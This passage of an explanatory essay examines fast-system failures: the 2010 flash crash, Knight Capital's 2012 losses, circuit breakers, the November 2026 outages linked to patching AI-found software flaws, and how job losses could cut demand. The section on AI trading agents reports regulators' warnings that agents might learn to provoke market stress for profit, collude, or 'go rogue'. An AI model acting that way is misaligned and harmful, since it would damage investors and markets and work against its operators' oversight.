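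Christiano expects more warning. He thinks less powerful systems will produce growth of perhaps 50% a year, years before AI can double the economy in a single year. Competition between countries might also weaken regulation. A country may tolerate rules that keep growth at 2% or 3%, but it would probably reconsider if its neighbours were growing by 20% or 30%. This reply depends on some country allowing rapid growth first, and on companies selling their best AI instead of keeping it for their own research. A government that waits for growth to rise before preparing for dangerous AI is relying on both conditions.

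## What happened when trading became faster than its supervisors?

Share trading became faster than human reactions before modern AI agents existed, but the wider economy did not speed up with it, and the companies whose shares were traded built factories and hired staff no faster than before. By about 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, reportedly accounted for more than half of trading volume. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that one company was spending $300 million on a transatlantic cable that would save five milliseconds. The problem was mainly speed, since most of the programs were simple.

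### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC's) *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* reconstructs the best-known failure. Staff from the CFTC and a second US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), needed almost five months to explain about half an hour of trading.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5%. There were also fewer buyers than usual for the E-mini, a futures contract for betting on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Standing offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

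| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start selling, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7%, and offers to buy drop below 1% of the morning's level |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
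| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, almost 1,000 points or about 9% down on the day |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |
| After the close | Exchanges agree to cancel more than 20,000 trades |

The fund company had used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours. This one took about 20 minutes, because high-frequency traders were rapidly trading contracts among themselves. If such trading raises volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program sells 3,600 a minute instead of 900, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

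The fall spread to shares within minutes. Chilton (2010) explained in *Crash Cart* that traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many firms' trading systems then shut themselves off because prices had moved so far, which left almost no serious buyers for some shares. Orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder offers to buy at one cent, which nobody had expected to use.

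One safety measure may have made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were moving sharply, to give buyers time to appear. But CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, found that orders went to other exchanges, which possibly had fewer buyers. The E-mini was already rising when Procter & Gamble fell from about $60 to $39.37 at 2:47:15 and Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent at 2:47:54.

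The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

People still disagree about the cause. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program did not push prices down, and that most of its sales came after the lowest point. The regulators' figures support the second claim, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. Prices then rose while it sold the rest, so the order cannot explain the crash unless the shortage of buyers is also taken into account. In 2015 US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders he intended to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty, but some economists think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

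### Tight coupling and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however careful their staff are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one part's failure reaches others before anyone can intervene. A university is complicated too, but it is not tightly coupled, because a cancelled lecture can wait until next week. Perrow called accidents in systems with both features "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

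The flash crash had both features. The fund company's program sold as instructed, the fast traders limited their own risk, and the New York exchange slowed trading to attract buyers. Each action was reasonable alone, but together they helped push the price of some shares down to one cent. The coupling was tight because the traders who linked futures to shares acted within seconds. The five-second pause loosened it by giving buyers time to place new orders, although nobody can prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause.

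Fast markets can also be hard to understand afterwards. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices rose sharply and fell back within about twelve minutes. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, official investigators examined data on individual participants and found no single clear cause.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure how complex or tightly coupled a system is before it fails. Other researchers cite aircraft carrier crews, who have run dangerous, tightly coupled operations for long periods with few serious accidents. The theory is more useful for finding where a delay or a spare part would help than for predicting a disaster.

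### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some fast accidents have much simpler causes. In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August its software sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight had written new software for a trading scheme that started that morning. A technician copied it to seven of the company's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones and had relied on a counter to stop once an order was filled. Knight had moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. When customers' orders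 reached the eighth server, Power Peg therefore kept sending new orders after it had filled the original ones.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of purchases and $3.15 billion of sales that it didn't want. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after the opening, but their monitoring tool could not stop the orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

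The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. Perrow would probably have called this a component failure rather than a normal accident. Since 2011, a rule had also required brokers to have automatic checks that block mistaken orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about its controls five months before the failure. The company paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under this rule.

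Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved most. They let the other trades stand because the traders on the other side had bought and sold in good faith. Knight needed $400 million from other financial firms to survive, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

### Crashes too short for anyone to see

Much smaller crashes are common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) examined US share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes, an average of more than ten each trading day. In each one, a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. The paper expanded on a 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*.

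Events longer than a second followed a power law, the statistical pattern that larger price movements usually follow, but shorter events departed from it. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that only machines set prices on timescales shorter than this.

Their model explains why markets run only by machines might be less stable. It has N traders, who all look at the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If there are more traders than strategies, many of them use the same one and buy or sell together. The typical size of a price swing is then at least about

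N / √(3 × 2^(m+1)),

and at most 1.4 times that. If there are more strategies than traders, it is about

√(N × (1 − N / 2^(m+1))).

When 1,000 traders look at three movements, they have only 16 strategies to choose from, and the typical swing is between 144 and 204 in the model's units. When they look at twelve, they have 8,192 strategies, and the typical swing falls to about 30. Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast programs must be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from.

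Ordinary market rules can explain many of the same events. Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 of these crashes and spikes from four very volatile months and traced 68% to intermarket sweep orders. A trader can use such an order to buy or sell immediately on one exchange, while sending separate orders to take the best price on each of the others. US rules protect only that best price. A large order can therefore use up the offers on one exchange at worse and worse prices, even though better offers remain elsewhere. In October 2008, a burst of 58 trades, all but the first of them sweep orders, lowered Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds, and the price recovered at once.

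*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events it studied. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found that a shortage of willing buyers or sellers was the main factor. A single order meeting too few buyers or sellers is a simpler explanation than many competing algorithms, and it fits both crashes and spikes.

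Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the ten most affected stocks all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested a hidden link with the financial crisis of 2008. But large orders are more common in a crisis, as Braun and colleagues point out, so the crisis could have caused the brief crashes.

The critics dispute what caused these events but do not dispute how fast they happened. Whichever explanation is right, nobody could have intervened in any of them. The events do little lasting damage because each directly affects a single stock. Years later there were still about a dozen a day, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, and many traders had stopped keeping track of them.

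### Pauses, price bands and checks

US exchanges have had circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading after a large fall, since shortly after the crash of October 1987. They were not triggered in May 2010 because the Dow fell by less than the required 10%. Under the rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

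Price bands protect individual stocks. Shares in a large company usually cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Regulators also banned the one-cent placeholder offers. These measures prevent absurd trades, so exchanges have fewer to cancel.

The bands themselves caused problems on 24 August 2015, when they set off almost 1,300 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned, partly because traders could not price a fund while many of the shares it owned were not trading. In January 2016, China's new circuit breakers closed the market twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the breakers. Investors may have hurried to sell before the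 next pause.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% circuit breaker stopped US trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the pauses had worked as intended, and found little sign that investors had rushed to sell ahead of them. The S&P 500 still ended one of those days 12% lower. The pauses gave investors time to think, but they still had good reasons to sell, so March 2020 is weak evidence about how well a pause stops a fall that machines cause by accident.

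Automatic checks on orders have also only partly worked. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

### AI trading agents

Regulators now worry that AI agents could create the kind of crowding in Johnson's model. Many firms might use agents built on the same few AI models, and those agents could respond similarly to the same news. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that such agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that they might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats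 to the whole financial system, returned to the subject in November and was also concerned about agents in payments and investment services (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

Agents might also cause trouble on purpose. In April 2025 the committee warned that AI models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, has since raised the possibility that agents could collude. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising.

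These warnings are about how AI agents might behave in future, not about a crash they have already caused. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue and partly because clients value personal relationships, though the traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports that other regulators have emphasised different dangers from AI, including high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

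### Why the economy did not collapse

The flash crash was over before most businesses could react to it, and ten minutes of low share prices would not lead a company to cancel a factory. The time of day also limited the damage. If prices had hit their low at the 4 pm close, mutual funds would have used them to value their customers' savings, and lenders might have demanded more collateral overnight. The crash still did some lasting harm. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes serious damage to ordinary investors' confidence, though the financial crisis had already shaken it.

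Share trading is also unusually easy to stop. US exchanges traditionally open for only six and a half hours a day, so everyone is used to waiting. Other systems are less forgiving:

| | Share trading | Payments | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a pause | Small for hours or even days | Small at first, then people miss wages and bills | A power cut |
| Reversing a mistake | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Often needs the recipient to return the money | Operators can restore power but not undo the damage |
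| Restarting | Minutes | Hours, with a backlog | Hours or days |

A short pause in payments does limited harm. In October 2014 the system that handles large payments between British banks failed for most of a working day. Some people could not complete house purchases on time, but the Bank of England kept the system open late and processed all the day's payments. A week-long failure would be far more harmful, because businesses would run out of cash to pay staff and suppliers.

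Power grids cannot pause, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Grids have circuit breakers too, but these protect equipment by disconnecting it, which can overload the lines that remain. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, mostly within about seven minutes, and cut off power to some 50 million people, in some areas for days. Alarm software had stopped working more than an hour before the failure spread, so operators did not realise how much trouble their grid was in.

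Customers could also replace Knight the same day by sending their orders to another broker. A city usually has only one electricity network, so the network is a much more serious weak link.

Markets recovered in 2010 partly because investors had a rough idea of what Procter & Gamble was worth, regardless of its quoted price. Grid engineers similarly know what voltage and frequency to aim for. People repairing software that nobody fully understands may have nothing similar to guide them, which is why Knight's technicians removed the code that worked.

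## Did AI-found software flaws cause the outages of November 2026?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase's banking services and a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) all failed. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but others in Washington soon began to say that AI had found so many flaws in existing software that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix them. If so, the outages were an early consequence of a partial takeoff, in which finding flaws had sped up without a matching increase in the speed of repairs.

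The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's failure to AI-found software flaws, and such flaws may have caused the banks' outages. They probably did not cause the air traffic control outage, and it is doubtful that they caused Microsoft's. United Airlines and Apple initially described their outages too vaguely to tell.

### From a flaw to a working patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a patch is an update that removes it. Getting from one to the other takes several steps, which AI has not sped up equally:

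| Step | What it involves | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searching code for mistakes an attacker could use | Much faster |
| Reporting | Telling the developers, who confirm that the flaw is real | Many more reports, which people still have to judge |
| Writing | Changing the code to remove the flaw | Faster, but AI is better at finding flaws than at fixing them |
| Testing | Checking that the change breaks nothing else | Partly faster, but every organisation has different systems to test |
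| Installing | Updating each affected machine and often restarting it | Still mostly human-paced |

Arun Sundararajan of New York University says in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that detection of software flaws has become dramatically better, but fixing them has not sped up to match.

Testing and installing are slow partly because one patch creates work for everyone who uses the software. The developers of a programming language can fix a flaw once, but a hospital may run an old booking program that depends on the behaviour the patch changes. The developers have never seen that program, so only the hospital can test whether it still works.

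Restarting a server adds a separate risk. A server may run for a year without a restart while staff change its settings, and a mistake in those settings may show up only at the next restart. The server can therefore fail after a patch even if the patch itself has no faults.

Organisations have limited time for these steps, because attackers can learn from a published patch that older copies of the software have a flaw. In November, Google reported that criminals were using AI to learn about flaws from patches (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

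### The flood of 2026

Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software developers early access so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) says that since then, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By 13 November the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.

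Microsoft's monthly security releases grew even faster. The figures for October come from a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc (2026) cites in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*:

| Monthly release | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 170 |
| July 2026 | 622, then a record |
| October 2026 | About 1,400, a new record |

Microsoft's customers install many fixes as a single update, so an eightfold rise in fixes does not mean eight times as much work for them. But a larger update changes more code, so it has more ways to break something, and when something breaks, staff have more changes to search through.

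These counts include flaws that people found and flaws that would do little harm, but not all of the additional flaws are trivial. A Google analysis found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes an estimate that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded were found in a single month this autumn. The estimate comes from a social media post, so it is only a rough guide.

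In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Developers released patches, and organisations had to install them urgently. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that this work caused some limited outages and delays. People disagree about whether patches for AI-found flaws also caused the larger failures in November.

Another warning came on 17 November, about a flaw in Java, which about 90% of the 500 largest US companies use. Calif, a security startup, had used AI to help find the flaw. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and US authorities urged organisations to install it. The failures at Microsoft, the aviation authority and JPMorgan had already happened by then, so the Java update can't explain them.

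Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Mythos had exposed. Few organisations can afford that many people, and new contractors probably know less than permanent staff about which of a bank's systems depend on one another. If patches still arrive faster than the larger team can handle them, the backlog keeps growing, as in the queue model.

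### Microsoft's email

Microsoft's outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November and lasted almost 24 hours. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, could not reach their mailboxes in the usual ways, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, though the severity varied by region and time. Microsoft declared the incident over early on Saturday, after clearing the backlog of email. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage affected 74 countries.

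Microsoft's preliminary report traced the failure to a defect in a fix for its gateway servers, which connect users to the email service. Microsoft had begun installing the fix in July. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, describes a hidden defect in Windows that affected only the configuration Exchange Online used. The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could have handled all three conditions together without the defect.

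As servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed their traffic, which would have put more load on the servers still working. This is an example of tight coupling. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were not responding. Microsoft had tested the servers under heavy load but missed the defect, partly because it had focused on weaker hardware.

Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tools caused the outage. A flaw found by AI could still have prompted the July fix, even if AI had no part in writing or installing it. Microsoft did not immediately explain what the fix was for, and it did not answer the Associated Press's request for more details. The 622 security fixes also came in July, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because a company of Microsoft's size changes its servers constantly. Even if the July fix was a security patch, its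 defect lay dormant for four months, which is consistent with rushed testing in July but not with systems breaking under a rush of patches in November.

### The nationwide ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, the communications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) became unstable. The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and the government stopped departures across the country. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., ending the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA says the stop did not directly cause all the cancellations. Airlines had plenty of working aircraft and crews, but could not use them without this one network.

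The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress the most detailed explanation on 1 December, as reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install a new router, a device that directs data through a network, in El Dorado, Arkansas. When he returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself. He forced the change through, and a backup copper line then flooded the network with signals.

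The companies involved dispute parts of this. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, by Newsweek's Lars Hanson (2026), reports that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA treats a "bad installation" as only the preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, acknowledged shortcomings in the government's oversight of its contractor, according to Ryan's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

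None of these explanations involves a patch for a security flaw. The technician was replacing old equipment in a network that still relied partly on copper wire. Similar failures happened before AI could find flaws in large numbers. In 2009 a technician misconfigured a router, which delayed 820 flights, and in 2023 contract workers deleted important files, which stopped flights nationwide. The ground stop shows that an old system can be fragile while people modernise it, but it gives little reason to blame AI.

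### The banks, United, the NSA and Apple

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts and sending money. The bank blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its premises. Its spokesman said other banks saw delays only in transactions that involved Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Zelle, a service for sending money between customers of different banks, was itself working.

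A bug and a patch could both have played a part, because a patch can introduce a bug or expose an existing one. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, linked the "banking outages" to badly installed patches. According to the Washington Sun, three people familiar with private talks said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc notes that The Next Web had not verified the Sun's report.

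These two accounts may not be independent, since Warner's office could have heard about the patches in the same talks. The number of banks affected is also unclear. Forlini lists outages that week at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, but Bussewitz and Sweet wrote on the Monday that Bank of America's services were working normally. If only JPMorgan had an outage, one bug would be enough to explain it. Separate outages at three banks within days would fit the patching explanation better.

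United Airlines delayed departures on the same Monday because of what it called an internal system outage. The outage affected tools that United uses to communicate with pilots, according to *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). United resolved it that day. The airline's description does not mention a patch or any other cause.

The NSA's failure on Tuesday 17 November has the strongest link to AI. The agency said that an internal network for classified information had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The two statements are consistent, since patching is a normal part of maintenance. Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies,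 so he is well placed to know, but he gave his explanation on the day of the failure, before a full investigation was possible.

Apple Music, the App Store and other Apple services also failed on Tuesday. Apple said an internal update had caused outages, but it did not say whether the update fixed a security flaw. Companies install internal updates for many other reasons.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Link to patches for AI-found flaws |
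|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft email and other services | Hidden defect in a July fix, exposed by heavy load | Weak: the purpose of the July fix is unclear |
| 13 November | US air traffic control network | Faulty router installation during modernisation (preliminary) | Very weak: the explanations do not involve security patches |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | Software bug in the bank's own hardware | Moderate: a senator's office and unnamed sources blame patches |
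| 16 November | United Airlines' internal system | Internal system outage | Unknown |
| 17 November | Classified NSA network | Routine maintenance | Strong: the intelligence director blamed PHP patches |
| 17 November | Apple services | Internal update | Unknown: the update may not have involved security |

### Separate failures under the same pressure

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said their causes were distinct, and Clayton told House lawmakers that they were separate failures associated with maintenance and technical changes. This is consistent with what Clayton said about the NSA. On an icy morning, several drivers may each crash after a different mistake, and the ice can still explain why there were so many crashes. Similarly, a large number of patches could explain why so many computer systems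 failed, even if they had no fault in common.

Suppose each patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage at an organisation. An organisation that installs 170 patches a month has about a 1.7% chance of an outage that month. With 1,400 patches, the chance is about 13%. If staff test less carefully and the risk from each patch doubles, the chance rises to about 24%. Among 100 such organisations, the number with an outage each month would go from about two to 24, even if none of the failures were connected. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and real patches are not independent of one another, but the example shows why separate causes do not settle whether AI-found flaws led to the outages.

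Several technology executives believe something like this happened. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of the outages. Jeff Collins of WanAware, an IT company, said that AI finds flaws at machine speed while testing remains at human speed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Warner concluded more broadly that AI is moving faster than our ability to manage its consequences.

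These people understand the pressure on security teams and describe it believably. But they were not reporting findings from investigations of particular outages, and some of their companies could gain sales from the concern. Warner himself said that investigators still needed to find out what caused the incidents. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

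The outages may also seem clustered partly because people were paying more attention. After millions of people lost their email and thousands of flights stopped, reporters and the public were looking for more failures. The hotel company Marriott had trouble with sign-ins on Tuesday, which might have attracted little notice in a quieter week. Knowing whether the week was unusual would require counting similar outages in other weeks in the same way.

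Faulty updates also caused large outages before the flood. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. One such update can do more damage than many smaller failures combined, so a few large outages are weak evidence that the general risk has risen.

No federal agency has published an account of the November failures as a group, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, also by Lars Hanson (2026). The board that once reviewed major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. Even with members, it might not have helped much, since it could not compel anyone to give evidence and none of its three completed reviews examined an accidental outage. For now, most of the evidence comes from organisations' accounts of their own failures.

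The two largest outages, at Microsoft and the FAA, have the most detailed explanations, and so far neither explanation supports the patching theory. The strongest evidence for the theory comes from an NSA network that the public does not use. The flood of AI-found flaws has strained the people who install patches, but the evidence that it caused most of the disruption in November is weak.

### Has the flood peaked?

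Even if the patching theory doesn't explain most of these outages, the strain could cause worse ones if it continues. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system and still leads its development, saw signs in early November that the flood of patches prompted by AI had peaked. But days later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reportedly warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

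The two men may be looking at different parts of the problem. Torvalds sees the patches that reach Linux, which has many skilled maintainers and which AI systems could search early because its code is public. Clinton's company builds the models, so he may know more about what the next ones can find. Torvalds could still be right even though total disclosures passed 100,000 on 13 November, because a running total rises even when fewer flaws are disclosed each month.

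If developers' workload peaked, the people who install patches would also have to wait for relief, because their backlogs would keep growing until patches arrived more slowly than they could install them.

Steinhauer expects the discovery of flaws to follow a bell curve, peaking and then declining as developers fix the underlying problems. A reader of Schneier's blog similarly argues that AI is mostly uncovering flaws that were already there, so each fix leaves fewer for attackers to use.

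A small model shows when this would work. Suppose a large body of software contains 100,000 flaws. Each month AI finds a fifth of those remaining, and developers fix everything it finds but add 1,000 new flaws in new code. AI finds 20,000 flaws in the first month and about 2,300 a month a year later. In the long run it finds 1,000 a month, as many as developers add. If AI later finds half of the remaining flaws each month, the backlog shrinks faster, but AI still finds 1,000 a month in the long run.

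The long-run size of the flood therefore depends on how many flaws people and AI put into new code, which is a concern now that AI writes so much of it. If developers added 3,000 flaws a month instead of 1,000, the long-run figure would triple. A better model could also start another wave by recognising kinds of flaw that earlier models missed. But developers can use the same models to check new code before they release it, when they can fix flaws without anyone else having to install a patch. If they do this consistently, the bell curve is plausible for old software.

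Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led a vulnerability response branch at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned against names like "vulnpocalypse" because they make the problem sound unsolvable. If the stock of old flaws is finite, much of the current work is temporary, and it makes sense to hire people to get through it. However, a power station or hospital is rid of these flaws only when someone installs the patches. Old equipment whose manufacturer no longer supplies patches may stay vulnerable until its owner replaces it.

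### The cost of patching too slowly

Organisations could reduce the risk of outages by testing each patch for longer, but attackers may exploit the flaw before the patch is installed. In March 2017 Microsoft released an update for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later the WannaCry attack spread to computers that had not installed the update, and England's National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. It would have been reasonable to test the update for a week or two, but not to delay it for two months.

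Steinhauer compares patching to repairing a cracked bridge. Closing the bridge disrupts traffic, but a collapse would be worse. The comparison works well for a serious flaw that attackers are likely to use. But engineers know a cracked bridge will get worse, whereas attackers may never use a particular software flaw.

An October report by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has the phrase *Discovery ≠ Exploitation* in its title. Hendrix and Faler also cite Dataminr, a company that monitors emerging risks, which questioned whether the feared wave of successful attacks was arriving. McMillan, however, describes relentless attacks that use AI, and so much demand for help that the specialists who respond to them are turning away business. Both accounts could be true if attackers are busier than before but use only a small share of the newly found flaws.

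That share matters a great deal to the decision about when to install a patch. Waiting for tests is worthwhile if

days of waiting × daily chance of an attack × cost of an attack < reduction in the chance of an outage × cost of an outage.

Suppose an attack would cost a company $100 million and an outage $10 million. A week of testing lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%, which is worth $150,000. If the chance of an attack through the flaw is 1 in 1,000 each day, waiting a week costs about $700,000 on average, so the company should install the patch at once. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, waiting costs about $70,000, so testing first is better. These figures are invented, but a similar calculation applies to any organisation. In this example, a tenfold error in the estimated chance of an attack would reverse the answer.

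AI makes this judgement harder because it also helps attackers, so a flaw that nobody would have bothered with last year may now be worth using. An organisation that treats all 1,400 fixes in a monthly release as emergencies will test most of them too little, but testing them all thoroughly may leave the few dangerous flaws open for too long. Engineers can usually reverse a bad patch within hours or days, but nobody can take back medical records that attackers have already copied.

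## Could job losses in the fast sectors make demand collapse?

A partial takeoff could also harm the economy without any computer failing. If AI replaces many people in the sectors it speeds up, they lose their wages and buy less. Much of the money that used to pay them goes to company owners, who are richer on average and save a larger share of what they receive. Other businesses then sell less and may cut jobs too. Total spending, which economists call demand, could therefore shrink just as the economy becomes able to produce more.

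In a full takeoff nearly everything would become cheaper, so even a small income might buy a lot. In a partial takeoff, a programmer who loses her job may get free software and legal advice, but her rent, childcare and dental treatment cost as much as before.

### A shortfall of 3%

Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income, and job losses from AI shift a tenth of those wages, or 6% of income, from workers to owners. If workers spent 90% of that money and owners spend only 40%, spending falls by half of the 6%, or 3% of income, before anyone responds.

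The shortfall can grow, because one person's spending is another's income. If all workers spend 90% of their income and all owners spend 40%, total household spending falls from 70% of national income before the layoffs to 67% afterwards. Investment and government purchases made up the other 30%. If those purchases stay the same, national income has to fall until they equal 33% of it, a drop of about 9%. For comparison, US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. This calculation leaves out taxes, imports and unemployment benefits, all of which would make the drop smaller.

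It also leaves out the ways an economy normally recovers:

| Response | What would remove or reduce the 3% shortfall | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Investment and government purchases rise from 30% to 33% of income | Companies expect too few customers to justify building more |
| Lower prices | Companies pass half their savings on to customers, which cuts the shortfall to 2.1% | Companies with little competition keep the savings |
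| New jobs | New work replaces a little over half of the lost wages | People lack the skills or licences, or employers expect weak sales |
| Interest rates | Cheaper loans persuade companies and households to spend more | Rates are already near zero, or few people want to borrow |
| Transfers | The government borrows 3.3% of income and gives it to displaced workers | Politicians refuse or act too late |

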